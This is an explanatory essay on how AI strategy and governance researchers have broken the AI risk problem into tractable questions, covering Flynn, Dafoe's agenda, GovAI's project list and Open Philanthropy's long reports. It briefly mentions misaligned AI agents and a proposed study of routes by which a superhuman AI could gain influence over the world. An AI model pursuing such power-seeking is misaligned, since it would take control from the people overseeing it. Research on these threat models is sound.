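# Research agendas for AI strategy: breaking the AI risk problem into questions a single researcher can answer

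## What an AI strategy question is, and what makes one worth answering

AI strategy is the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with very capable AI. It aims to help people make practical decisions, such as which grants a foundation should make, what laws a government should write, and when an AI company should consider a system fit for release. They would all decide better if they knew, for example, how soon much more capable systems will arrive, or whether a few companies or many will build them. Many people in the field worry most that the transition could end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

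"How to get through the transition" is too broad a question to research directly. Since about 2014, researchers have tried to break it into pieces small enough for one person to work on but still useful to someone who has to act.

### Strategy, governance and policy

The definition comes, slightly shortened, from Flynn (2017), *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Carrick Flynn, who then managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, included political, economic, military, governance and ethical matters in the subject. The post is now headed "No longer endorsed", so it is evidence of how the field looked in 2017, not of Flynn's current views. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, defined strategy by its purpose, as research that informs interventions towards some goal. In AI strategy, that goal is making AI go better. This includes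 forecasting and the research side of AI governance. The two definitions cover much the same work, but Stein-Perlman's is stricter because it excludes any study that could never inform an intervention.

AI governance is the wider term. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy used it for the norms, laws, policies, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society. The term also covers the study of these things. Open Philanthropy cared most about *transformative AI*, meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Even fairly narrow systems that don't think like a person would qualify, in a worst case, if they ran parts of American and Russian nuclear command and accidentally set off a large war.

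*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) arranges the work on a spectrum from foundational to applied. ("Longtermist" describes people who give great weight to the very long-run future.) At the foundational end, strategy research identifies good high-level goals, such as reducing companies' incentive to race each other. Tactics research then looks for plans that serve those goals, such as practices that let a developer prove its claims about its own safety work. People then turn a plan into wording that a ministry or company could adopt, lobby for it, and carry it out. The later stages also inform the earlier ones, since a plan is poor if no legislature would pass it.

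The field began very small. Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, published around the same time as Flynn's post, gave a "nearly comprehensive" list of eight places for research on the long-term questions: a few university centres and think tanks, and the AI developers DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. Clarke guessed in 2022 that around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted 49 organisations and about 500 full-time staff in non-technical AI safety, with growth of roughly 30% a year. That count includes advocacy and ordinary policy work, so it is a poor measure of how many people do strategy research proper.

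### Why the problem resists division

The AI risk problem is hard to divide among researchers because its parts mostly depend on one another. Clarke gives examples of how an answer to one question changes which other questions matter. If transformative AI is close, slowly building a large body of experts looks like a poor plan. If progress comes in a sudden jump, only a handful of actors will matter, and most of the value lies in influencing them. If most of the danger comes from misaligned AI agents (systems that pursue aims their designers did not intend), governance should concentrate on whoever builds them first. So a researcher asking whether a law would help has to make assumptions about timing, speed and the source of the danger, each of which is a research subject of its own. The political scientist Ben Garfinkel made the same point in a note to Flynn's post. He wanted a good taxonomy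 of the ways AI might develop, so that people could say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C, which nobody could do in 2017.

Feedback is also scarce. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) contrasted ordinary personal aims with very large ones. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career, and they have found out what works. Someone trying to improve the whole long-run future deals mostly with things nobody has experienced. The arrival of very capable AI is one example, because it happens once, and a mistaken theory about it can look as good as a correct one for years.

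For many goals, it is also unclear whether reaching them would do good, a problem Open Philanthropy called *sign uncertainty*. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving the lead to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare. Open Philanthropy illustrated the effect of this uncertainty with a $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect, it is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt. Advance warning of the harmful case would therefore be worth 20 units, as much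 as the risky grant itself.

Sign uncertainty mainly applies to what the field calls *intermediate goals*. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Examples include developing cheaper malaria vaccines in global health and tightening regulation of AI in AI governance. The survey listed 53 intermediate goals.

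A *crucial consideration* is a point that would overturn a conclusion about what to do, rather than just adjust it. Bostrom illustrates this with a hiker who is working out how much water to carry and then notices that the compass needle has come loose, which makes the water much less important. His longer example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises medicine and clean energy, which favors funding it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, which favors not funding it. But somebody will build it anyway, so responsible people had better get there first. They are already ahead, though, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare. However, nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way. Bostrom continued for several more steps, the advice flipped at nearly every one, and he saw no clear reason to think he had reached the last. An AI strategy researcher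 may therefore do careful work on one step of an argument that the next step makes irrelevant.

On this account, the field lacks *strategic clarity*, which means knowing enough about the situation to tell which aims would reduce the risk. For instance, a funder that knew whether faster or slower AI progress was safer could tell which of two opposite kinds of project to fund. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, named the lack of strategic clarity as one of three bottlenecks. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) separated clarity from consensus. Several groups could each have a clear and well-founded plan, disagree with one another, and still do useful work, as long as they don't wreck each other's efforts.

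### Ways of cutting it up

Researchers have tried at least six ways of breaking the AI risk problem into smaller questions. They can divide it by subject, so that one person studies international politics and another studies computer hardware. They can split a large estimate or argument into its factors or premises and put a number on each. They can start from a decision somebody faces and work out what that person would need to know. They can replace a vague disagreement with the question of whether a specific event will happen by a given date. They can write a detailed scenario and see which questions come up in it. Or they can sort questions by when answers are needed, and postpone those that can wait until AI systems can do much of the research.

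All of these depend on somebody having already made the questions clear enough to divide. Flynn called this preliminary work disentanglement research, and in 2017 he thought the field needed it more than anything else.

Stein-Perlman's post is the fullest catalogue of starting points, with ten "frames" that overlap a good deal. Some start with an actor, such as an AI company or a government. The researcher asks what the actor could do, what it would be good for it to do and what its incentives are, then looks for a way to get it to act better. The ideal product is a playbook, which maps possible observations about the world to plans. A related frame looks for useful actions that an actor would happily take but has not thought of. To help find them, Stein-Perlman listed kinds of action open to governments (regulate, nationalise, fund research, sign treaties) and to AI companies (publish or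 withhold research, merge, submit to an outside auditor). Other frames start with outcomes. The researcher builds a detailed causal model of how things go wrong, or a *theory of victory*, which is an account of how they go right. Another frame is nearcasting, Holden Karnofsky's term for asking what to do if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. Stein-Perlman called the post "exploratory, brainstormy" and did not say which frame is best.

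### What an answer is worth

A catalogue of frames produces far more questions than anyone can answer, so the field needs some way to choose. The standard tool comes from decision theory. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment* (2020), a paper about protecting the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961, and notes uses in medicine, economics, farming and ecology. The *value of information* is the expected value of the best action after a study, minus the expected value of the best action without it:

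value of a study = Σ P(result) × max E[value of action | result] − max E[value of action]

The maximum is over the available actions, and the sum is over the study's possible results. *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford teaching slide, gives two consequences: free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off, and information has no value if it will not change the decision.

As an invented example, suppose a funder can either back a careful AI company or do nothing. Backing the company is worth +10 if alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what their designers intend) is easy, and −10 if it is hard, perhaps because the money only speeds up a dangerous race. Doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that alignment is easy, the expected value of backing the company is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. The funder should therefore back it only when *p* is above 50%.

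Suppose the funder starts at exactly 50%, where both actions are worth 0. A study is equally likely to move the estimate to 70% or 30%. At 70% the funder backs the company, for an expected value of 4, and at 30% it does nothing, for 0. The average is 2, and since the best action without the study was worth 0, the study is worth 2.

If the funder instead starts at 20%, a study that moves the estimate to 30% or 10% is worth nothing. The funder learns something about alignment, but backing the company is worth −4 in one case and −8 in the other, so the funder does nothing whatever the result.

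| Chance of "easy" before | Possible results of the study | Best action without it | Average best action with it | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% or 30%, equally likely | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 55% or 45%, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 30% or 10%, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 40% or 0%, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | certainty: "easy" one time in five | 0 | 2 | 2 |

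The bottom two rows show that a funder at 20% still has reason to ask the question. A study that settled it would be worth 2, but a partial answer, even one that moved the estimate by 20 points, would be worth nothing, because it would leave the funder on the same side of the line.

Whether a question is worth answering also depends on who is deciding. A second imaginary funder would lose only 2, instead of 10, if alignment proved hard. It should back the company whenever *p* is above about 17%, and the study that moves *p* from 20% to either 30% or 10% is worth 0.4 to it.

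### Three tests for a question

Real strategy questions rarely have specified payoffs, and almost nobody in the field does the full calculation. But the quantities that determine the result in the example suggest three rougher tests.

*Importance* is how much is at stake in the decision. If the funder's gains and losses were ten times larger, the study starting from 50% would be worth 20 instead of 2. In an account of leverage, Stein-Perlman tries to assess importance across possible futures by weighting each future by its probability and asking how much better it would go if people worked on it. If preparation raises the chance *p* of a good outcome along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, extra work does the most good where *p* is 50%. Elsewhere it does 4*p*(1 − *p*) times as much, which is 36% as much at *p* = 10% and about 4% at *p* = 1%. There are reasons not to rely heavily on this result.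 Stein-Perlman suspected that the true curve falls off less sharply, and admitted to being confused about what *p* is in any given future. The formula also fails when we don't know whether a future is nearly safe or nearly doomed, because *p* may average 50% even though the future is hard to improve in either case.

*Bearing on a decision* is the chance that some plausible answer would change what somebody does. The forecaster Eli Lifland, commenting on a draft of Stein-Perlman's post, suggested naming a particular person whose actions the research should inform, partly because the researcher can then ask that person whether it did. Stein-Perlman agreed in part, but feared that most people act badly on the information they have and misjudge what they need to know. Both points seem right. It is a bad sign for a question if no one can name a decision-maker it would inform, but a decision-maker's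 lack of interest doesn't prove that the question is not worth answering.

*Tractability for one person* is how far a single researcher could move a reasonable reader's estimate in the time available. In the example, a study of a more tractable question would shift the estimate from 50% to 70% or 30%, rather than to 55% or 45%. Muehlhauser thought strategy research has to be likely correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to guide action, and that doing all three at once is very hard. Clarke advised researchers, particularly junior ones, to choose narrow questions. For example, it is easier to study how performance changes with size in large language models than in deep learning generally, and easier to study the risk from AI agents that seek influence than the risk from advanced AI as a whole.

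These tests conflict because narrowing a question makes it easier to answer but usually makes the answer less likely to change which of two actions someone chooses. Much of the disagreement over research agendas is about how to trade off how easy a question is to answer against how likely the answer is to affect a decision.

The tests also handle some kinds of research badly. The calculation needs a fixed list of actions, and some of the best research adds an action to the list. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gave the example of the Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. Once it had happened, people in other fields could think of "doing something like Asilomar". Clarke's category of exploratory research scores poorly on bearing for the same reason, because researchers look into a subject such as China's industrial policy before they know which later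 questions the work will serve. The search for crucial considerations also scores poorly for this reason.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Flynn held that, apart from a few safe recommendations such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races, people should wait for a clearer strategic picture before proposing policy, because a law or a race is much easier to start than to reverse. A commenter replied that other people, less concerned with rigour and welfare, would not wait, and would gain influence that latecomers could not easily win back. Research also takes time. If a decision will be made by next spring regardless, even an excellent answer in the autumn is no use to the person who had to make it.

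## From lists of questions to a field-wide agenda, 2014–2021

### The first lists

The first people to break up the AI risk problem wrote lists. In *AI risk & opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) listed the strategic questions that seemed critical and asked readers which would be easiest to make progress on. At the time, he ran the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group. Some of his questions were about the world, such as how to lower the risk of an AI arms race, or how an economy would work once software could copy a human brain. Others were about the small group of people worried about AI, such as how to raise more money, or how to ensure a team building a safe AI kept its altruistic intentions. An economist could spend a productive year on the brain-copying question, but it is harder to see how a researcher would work on the one about altruistic intentions.

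Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* went much deeper. It has no list of open questions, but people used it as one. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) still referred newcomers to four chapters of *Superintelligence*, which cover how fast AI could improve itself, whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, what would happen if many powerful systems existed side by side, and the strategic picture as a whole.

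These chapters call for quite different kinds of project. On speed, Bostrom split the question into two quantities:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles, progress is twice as fast, unless recalcitrance also doubles, in which case the speed doesn't change. A computer scientist could look for evidence on whether each improvement takes more effort than the one before, and an economist could model how effort would grow once AI did part of the research.

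The questions in the chapter on the strategic picture also need philosophers. Bostrom compared a person-affecting standpoint, which asks whether a change is good for people who already exist, with an impersonal one, which gives them no special weight and counts new happy lives as a gain. The person-affecting standpoint gives more reason to want AI soon, because people alive now will die without the medicine it might bring. He also discussed differential technological development, the idea of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which requires somebody to work out which are which.

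Muehlhauser's *How to study superintelligence strategy*, also from 2014, was another list of strategic questions. A companion document, Grace and Muehlhauser's *Project guide*, shows how a researcher might work on one of them. It proposes compiling the concrete ways in which an AI that outperformed humans at all mental work could gain influence over the world. The researcher would collect ideas from an online forum, experts and fiction, assess how plausible each one was, and leave out anything dangerous to publish. They would then write up the results in academic style, and the guide lists five journals that might publish them. One person with a broad knowledge of computer science could complete the project alone.

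Grace and Muehlhauser gave two reasons for doing this project. Knowing the routes would show whether surveillance or better security could block them, and people might take the risk more seriously if they could picture it. Both are good reasons, but they don't establish whether a researcher should do this project before the others.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described technical problems that a machine-learning researcher could start on immediately. Someone on an online forum then asked whether strategy had an equivalent that would tell newcomers what strategy research was, what skills it took and which specific problems to work on. One reader replied that nobody seemed to have written one and that *Superintelligence* came closest, and another pointed to Muehlhauser's list. Daniel Dewey's *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* had taken a first step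 in 2015 by dividing the field into technical foresight, strategy and system design. These categories help people see where a piece of work belongs, but the paper didn't divide strategy into smaller questions.

### Flynn's case for untangling first

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn argued that strategy had no such list because its questions were still too entangled. Flynn thought that very few people could untangle them, that each success would create work for many others, and that most policy work should wait until the questions were untangled. The post's "No longer endorsed" label doesn't show which of these claims Flynn gave up. Readers disputed all of them at the time.

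Flynn used "entangled" to mean that the field lacked clear concepts and methods as well as answers. Garfinkel's example in the notes was that the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the engineer Eric Drexler had each described how AI might develop, but had trouble explaining to one another exactly what they meant because terms like "recursive self-improvement" were so vague. Flynn had heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker computer security might be helpful, all of which he found very counter-intuitive. If ordinary rules of thumb can fail that badly, it makes sense to clarify the questions before trying to answer them.

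Reviewers of the draft mostly accepted that this kind of research existed, but disagreed about how many well-defined questions were already available and whether answering those would do more good than producing new ones. A commenter with experience of medicine had a more basic objection. He or she argued that if ten clever outsiders tried to list every possible hypothesis about how the medical establishment works, they would mostly produce nonsense that somebody with years in the profession could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated, so some of what looks like conceptual confusion may be ignorance of how they operate. This seems right for a question like how a state would take control of an AI company, but it doesn't help with the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because nobody has experience of an intelligence explosion.

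The claim that few people can do disentanglement research had the weakest support. Flynn had tried it and failed, and had seen people he considered much more capable struggle too. He could recognise good work but had no idea how anyone produced it, and in a footnote he advised beginners to read around, find a topic and "do magic". He thought of the ability as an aptitude, like an ear for languages, that didn't go along with other talents, and the only sign that someone had it was that they had already done such research.

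This is one recruiter's impression, and the post's main example of success is one man, Bostrom. Recruiters who look only for a track record will also find few candidates, however many people could learn the skill. One commenter suggested that if good work is as easy to recognise as Flynn says, recruiters could set a badly defined question, ask for a two-page answer and see who does well. Another commenter had searched the websites of two leading institutes for the word "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples. A reply compared disentanglement to very good analytic philosophy and offered as examples Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics.

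Jade Leung, who had reviewed the draft, made more practical suggestions. A researcher could model one part of the problem, with its variables and the links between them, or break a future scenario into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every case. Most graduate students could at least attempt this.

Flynn expected each success to create jobs for "dozens or hundreds" of other people. A commenter doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear, since foreseeing every way a policy could go wrong is a bit like foreseeing every way an AI design could. Staffing was a practical obstacle too, as the Future of Humanity Institute alone needed to fill four operations posts within months. A reviewer pointed out that the field needed new institutions to house the research, but nobody could know which ones to build until the research had made progress. Three years later another commenter asked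 Flynn how the untangling had gone, and nobody in the thread answered.

Later events support only half of this claim. Flynn had assumed that strategic direction and policy recommendations would follow once the questions became tractable. By 2021 researchers had plenty of small, clear questions to choose from and had produced good projects for years, but they still didn't know what to recommend, and Muehlhauser was still naming the lack of strategic clarity as a bottleneck.

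Flynn advised waiting, as he thought it unclear whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, whether they should set up a national AI laboratory, and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments, sited in neutral countries, to his few safe recommendations. Brundage replied in the notes that a large new project might leak information and make the subject more political. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections. Flynn had considered his proposal fairly robust, yet a colleague quickly found a serious alternative, which is evidence for Flynn's caution. In his own guide, Brundage also put research ahead of advocacy for the time being, because there were so few good proposals to advocate.

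However, the commenter who warned that other people would not wait claimed an inside view of Washington and had specific evidence. China had released a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and American think tanks were setting up AI programmes and hiring. Early proposals also let critics find the flaws, and a reversible mistake does less harm when people make it early. Flynn's strongest reason for waiting was that laws are hard to undo, but that also makes it matter a great deal who writes the first ones, and waiting leaves that to others. This was probably the weakest part of his argument. The commenter suggested studying which policy mistakes governments can reverse, which would have been a good project for one person.

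### Dafoe's map of the field

Flynn had told readers to expect a broad research agenda from the institute. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who worked at Yale and Oxford, wrote the first draft in July 2017 and published version 1.0 in August 2018. Dafoe called the subject AI governance but defined it in almost the same words Flynn had used for AI strategy. He divided it into three clusters and explained them by comparison with building a new city.

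| Cluster | In the city | Subjects | A question from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Possible capabilities, measuring and forecasting progress, AI safety | How much does safety add to the cost of a system? |
| AI politics | What developers, residents and businesses want, and how they could harm one another | Domestic politics, the international economy, international security | Are races more dangerous when the leader is only just ahead? |
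| Ideal governance | Master plans for the best city | Values, institutions, positive visions | What is the least intrusive way to keep AI development safe? |
| Policy (only in the 2017 draft and the 2019 slides) | The actual policies for building it | Turning long-term goals into near-term action | What should a government do now? |

Flynn's post quotes the draft, which had four clusters. The published agenda lacks the one on policy, so it has no cluster for the work closest to people making decisions. The policy cluster reappears in conference slides by Dafoe (2019). The name of the ideal governance cluster also changed. In CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of a talk Dafoe gave at a Stanford security centre, it is called just "AI governance" and includes the question of what options are available.

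Dafoe began the technical landscape cluster by asking whether progress would be rapid and broad. He put this question first because a yes would make much of the rest of the cluster pointless. If most important capabilities arrive at about the same time, there is no point studying which will come first.

He described several ways this could happen and gave a small model of one of them in a footnote. Suppose progress depends on three inputs and is only as high as the lowest, so that *f*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*). If *Y* and *Z* are both 1 and *X* is 0, progress is 0. When *X* rises to 1, progress jumps to 1, although the other two haven't changed. Computing power, for example, could increase for years with little visible effect until somebody found the algorithm that made use of it. With this model, a researcher can replace a vague question about sudden progress with a better one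 about which input is in shortest supply.

Dafoe sorted views on safety by how much preventing catastrophe would add to the cost of developing a system. The easy view puts the increase at about 1–10%, the medium view at perhaps 10–100%, and the hard view at more than that. People who hold the medium view disagree about incentives. Some think companies already have good enough reasons to be careful. Others think they will after a few accidents, or that humanity will manage somehow, or that competition will lead companies to neglect safety despite good intentions. Dafoe pointed out that relying on accidents works only if survivable ones come first. Much of the political problem depends on these cost estimates, because a company in a close race could probably afford to spend an extra 5% on safety but could hardly double its costs unless its rivals agreed to do the same.

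The politics cluster has some questions that a specialist could answer alone. Dafoe thought it plausible that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he asked whether that result was robust. He cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. A game theorist could work out which assumptions produce each result. The answer would matter to a leading AI company deciding whether to keep its research secret, because secrecy protects its lead.

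Dafoe also listed six conditions that make international agreements more likely, and judged that AI did worse than other fields on four of them. For example, it is hard to agree on what counts as compliance and to check it quickly, and the side that keeps its word could lose a lot if the other cheats. He still thought an international agency that set safety standards was feasible. The most far-reaching option he considered was a world authority that would develop the dangerous technology itself and keep a monopoly on it.

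Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and among the people working on these questions. Its main difficulty is a conflict between security and autonomy. An institution able to shut down a dangerous AI project anywhere may need extensive surveillance or a great deal of power, which would give a would-be tyrant a strong reason to capture it. Dafoe wanted political scientists to work on this because they already study how constitutions prevent such capture.

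### From a heading to a finished project

The agenda gets more practical further down. Its work on the technical landscape includes assessing AI progress, which in turn includes measuring the inputs to that progress. Dafoe suggested five main inputs: computing power, talent, data, insight and money. He wanted figures for each important country and organisation, and he singled out China as poorly understood and possibly pivotal. A footnote cites Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a single-author report on the components, capabilities and likely consequences of China's plan to lead the world in AI.

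Each narrower question made the work easier. "What are the technical constraints on AI?" could occupy a whole institute, whereas one person who knows China can find out what it has and what it plans to do. Flynn's list of the expertise the field needed began with knowledge of Chinese politics, Mandarin or the Chinese machine-learning community. The answer about China has some bearing on decisions, because an American official who overestimates China's position will see more reason to hurry. Ding's report came out five months before version 1.0 of the agenda, though, so it didn't start from the published heading. Another researcher could take up a harder question in the footnote, whether China could become the decisive leader in AI without making its science more open.

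The Dafoe slides also list Garfinkel under the political implications of cryptography and, with Dafoe, under the strategic properties of AI. Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues had surveyed AI researchers. According to the agenda, the median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would beat all humans at all tasks within ten years, and about 25% within twenty. Dafoe warned against relying on these figures, since nobody knew how well the respondents judged probabilities.

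Dafoe deliberately gave researchers little guidance on which heading to start with. He told them to look for questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and that suited their abilities and interests. A question was more likely to be tractable if they could study it in isolation or reduce it to a matter of fact. His simplest rule was to begin with whatever interested them most and "start furiously working". In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world…*, he similarly advised newcomers against hunting for the single most valuable problem.

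He reasoned that the research community had a vast range of work to do, so people should specialise. This is good advice in a large field, where somebody will get round to most of the important questions, but it is less convincing in a small one. By Clarke's guess, only around 60 people worked in this field even four years later, so each person who picked a less important question may have left a more important one with nobody working on it.

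### The 2021 list of short projects

In 2021 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe had led, produced something much closer to what the forum reader had asked for. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, by Anderljung and Carlier, collected suggestions from people at GovAI for junior researchers who didn't know what to work on. It listed 14 ideas, plus four about computing power. Some would take a few months and others a whole doctorate. Anderljung and Carlier offered to help researchers find mentors and to tell them if somebody was already working on the same thing.

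Several entries correspond to parts of Dafoe's agenda. He had written that countries might support their own AI industries, as strategic-trade theory would predict, and one entry is a review of that theory. He had also worried that lie detection could strengthen dictators, and another entry is about mind-reading technology. Many of the rest are historical comparisons, such as with American nuclear strategists in the early Cold War or past fears about nanotechnology. These are good projects for a beginner because the events are over and the documents exist. But the reader still has to work out what each case implies for a decision about AI, which is usually the difficult part.

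One of the ideas was to learn from the history of broader impact statements. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had started requiring authors to describe the wider consequences of their work. Carlier and three co-authors carried out this idea later in 2021 by publishing a study of those statements.

Another entry was whether AI would have a "California effect". The name comes from California's strict limits on car emissions. Manufacturers found it easier to meet them everywhere than to build two kinds of car, so the limits spread without other states having to copy them. If AI rules spread the same way, a campaigner who won in one large market could affect others too. In a 2022 report, Anderljung and Charlotte Siegmann took up a similar question about the European version, the "Brussels effect".

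The four computing ideas included China's access to advanced chips and whether the companies that rent out computing power could serve as a point of control. Two later forum posts, *Transformative AI and Compute* (September 2021) and one on the role of commodity hardware (March 2022), link back to the list. The links show that the subject attracted work quickly, but not that anyone chose it because it was on the list. Compute governance later became influential.

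In two of these three cases, one of the list's own compilers did the work. They were well placed to do it, but the list was meant for other people. A commenter asked Anderljung and Carlier to report later on how many readers had filled in their form and how much good it had done. The reply was friendly but contained no numbers. Anderljung and Carlier also said that they weren't presenting these ideas as the top priorities, and that each idea was only the view of whoever wrote it.

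### Choosing questions by disagreement

In 2020, a year before the GovAI list, a small research group called Convergence Analysis used a different rule to choose questions for its collection "Crucial questions for longtermists". The collection covers threats to the long-run future in general, with AI as one branch among several. The group mainly looked for questions on which longtermists disagreed in ways that helped explain why they favoured different strategies. It also included questions whose answers some people thought would change their plans, and questions that some had apparently never noticed. It left out anything on which practically all longtermists agreed.

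The result is a tree of questions. Under AI, one large question is how much longtermists should prioritise the subject. That depends partly on whether other people will handle safety and governance well enough without them, which in turn depends on whether companies will solve safety problems just to make their products more useful, and whether clearer evidence of danger will appear later and improve behaviour. A funder who came to believe both would have reason to move money from AI to, say, preventing pandemics. The tree therefore shows how the answer to a small question could affect a decision, which Dafoe's agenda seldom does.

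The tree covers AI governance itself in much less detail. Convergence Analysis gave the whole subject one entry, on how important governance, strategy and policy work is and which types matter most. Dafoe had written about fifty pages on the more detailed questions that would fall under it. The two documents fit together fairly well, since the tree helps a funder decide whether to pay for governance research and Dafoe's agenda shows a researcher what there is to work on.

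Selecting questions by disagreement misses any mistaken belief that everyone in a small community shares. Flynn had reported a "wide consensus" in 2017 that it was too early to propose most policies, and outsiders might have found this the most doubtful belief of all. This collection did not rank its questions either. Convergence Analysis left three tasks to later work: surveying what people believed, mapping how those beliefs led to strategies, and building models in which readers could enter their own estimates and see what followed.

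### What subject headings are good for

Dividing the problem by subject makes recruiting easier. An economist or a lawyer can see from Dafoe's contents page where they might be useful, without first forming a view on how the arrival of advanced AI will go. The clusters include notes on which specialists they need, such as scholars of religion for ideal governance. Subject headings also last well, because new discoveries rarely make a heading like "international security" obsolete. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review meant to help "disentangle and consolidate the field", still starts with technical matters such as possible forms of AI and timelines.

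A map of subjects also shows where little work is being done. Dafoe could see that ideal governance was underdeveloped because he had given it a heading and then found little to put under it. A list of whatever questions interested people would not have shown this.

The lack of a ranking is partly a choice. Dafoe's agenda contains several remarks that could have become one. He wrote that the questions on domestic politics generally matter less if AI with broad human-like reasoning arrives within ten years, and that work on the international economy matters most as long as AI gives no strategic military advantage. A researcher with firm views on timing could use these remarks, together with his point about rapid progress, to decide what to skip. But they are scattered through a long document, and Dafoe didn't assemble them into advice. Anyone who wanted a ranking had to wait for later attempts,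 such as Holden Karnofsky's list of important questions.

The missing link to decisions is harder to repair, because a real decision raises questions under several headings. Suppose a legislator wants to know whether to make AI developers strictly liable for accidents, one of the questions Flynn had left open. Liability makes companies pay after an accident, so it depends on survivable accidents happening before unsurvivable ones, which is a question for AI safety. It might drive companies abroad, which is a question for international political economy. It might also slow a careful leader and help a reckless rival, which is a question about race dynamics. Even if specialists did excellent work on each part, the legislator would still need someone else to judge how likely each effect is and whether the law is worth passing.

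## One researcher, one large question: the long reports of 2020–2022

A foundation has to make that overall judgement itself, because it must decide whether to pay for the work. Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance grants begins with a case where research had made such a decision easy. As the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, two American foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their report to the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later recalled building a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. By 2013 the programme Nunn and Lugar created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

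Stray warheads were obviously bad, but in AI governance it was much more often unclear whether pursuing a goal would help or harm. Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals to offer applicants because its view of the goals' effects kept changing.

### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser gave three reasons why he couldn't spend money in this area as fast as he wanted. One was a shortage of people. He estimated that a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of them had the skills or interest for AI governance. Most of his grants therefore supported people who didn't share his concern with the very long run. He could have funded more of them, but he lacked the strategic clarity to know which goals to pay them to pursue.

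The remaining bottleneck was defining research that would supply this clarity and that someone without a longtermist outlook could do. People's outlook affects how they approach a question. An economist asked whether faster AI progress is good might reasonably study wages and growth for two years and never get to the risk of extinction. Longtermists were too few to do the research themselves, couldn't easily hand it to outsiders, and without the results didn't know what else to ask outsiders to do.

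Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other veterans of the field, but there were very few goals they agreed would do more good than harm. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress was safer and whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with familiar methods. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps just because there were more veterans. Some disagreement is normal on questions this hard, but he found it worse here than among longtermists working on pandemics.

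By 2021, several people, including him, had tried to fix this without clearly getting far. That year he suggested that newcomers first work in government or at a leading AI company, or else answer a narrow question chosen by somebody with that experience, even if the newcomers themselves didn't fully see why it mattered.

### The worldview investigation

A year later, Muehlhauser (2022) described a more ambitious kind of project, the worldview investigation, in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*. He defined it as a relatively thorough report that gives a tentative numerical best guess at the answer to a fundamental question, such as when transformative AI will arrive, how hard alignment will be, or which theories of victory are most desirable and feasible. A report could also qualify by examining one consideration that should noticeably shift the answer.

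Dafoe divided the subject among specialists, whereas in these long reports one person follows a question through every speciality it touches. The author still has to break the question into parts, but then has to combine them into an answer.

Muehlhauser's examples were long. Open Philanthropy's series on when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive came to about 1,185 pages, at 300 words to a page. It consisted mainly of five reports, including Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) ran to about 90 pages. Muehlhauser's own 2017 report on consciousness ran to about 485 pages and helped Open Philanthropy decide to expand its animal welfare grants to fish. He named no comparable decision that came out of the AI reports.

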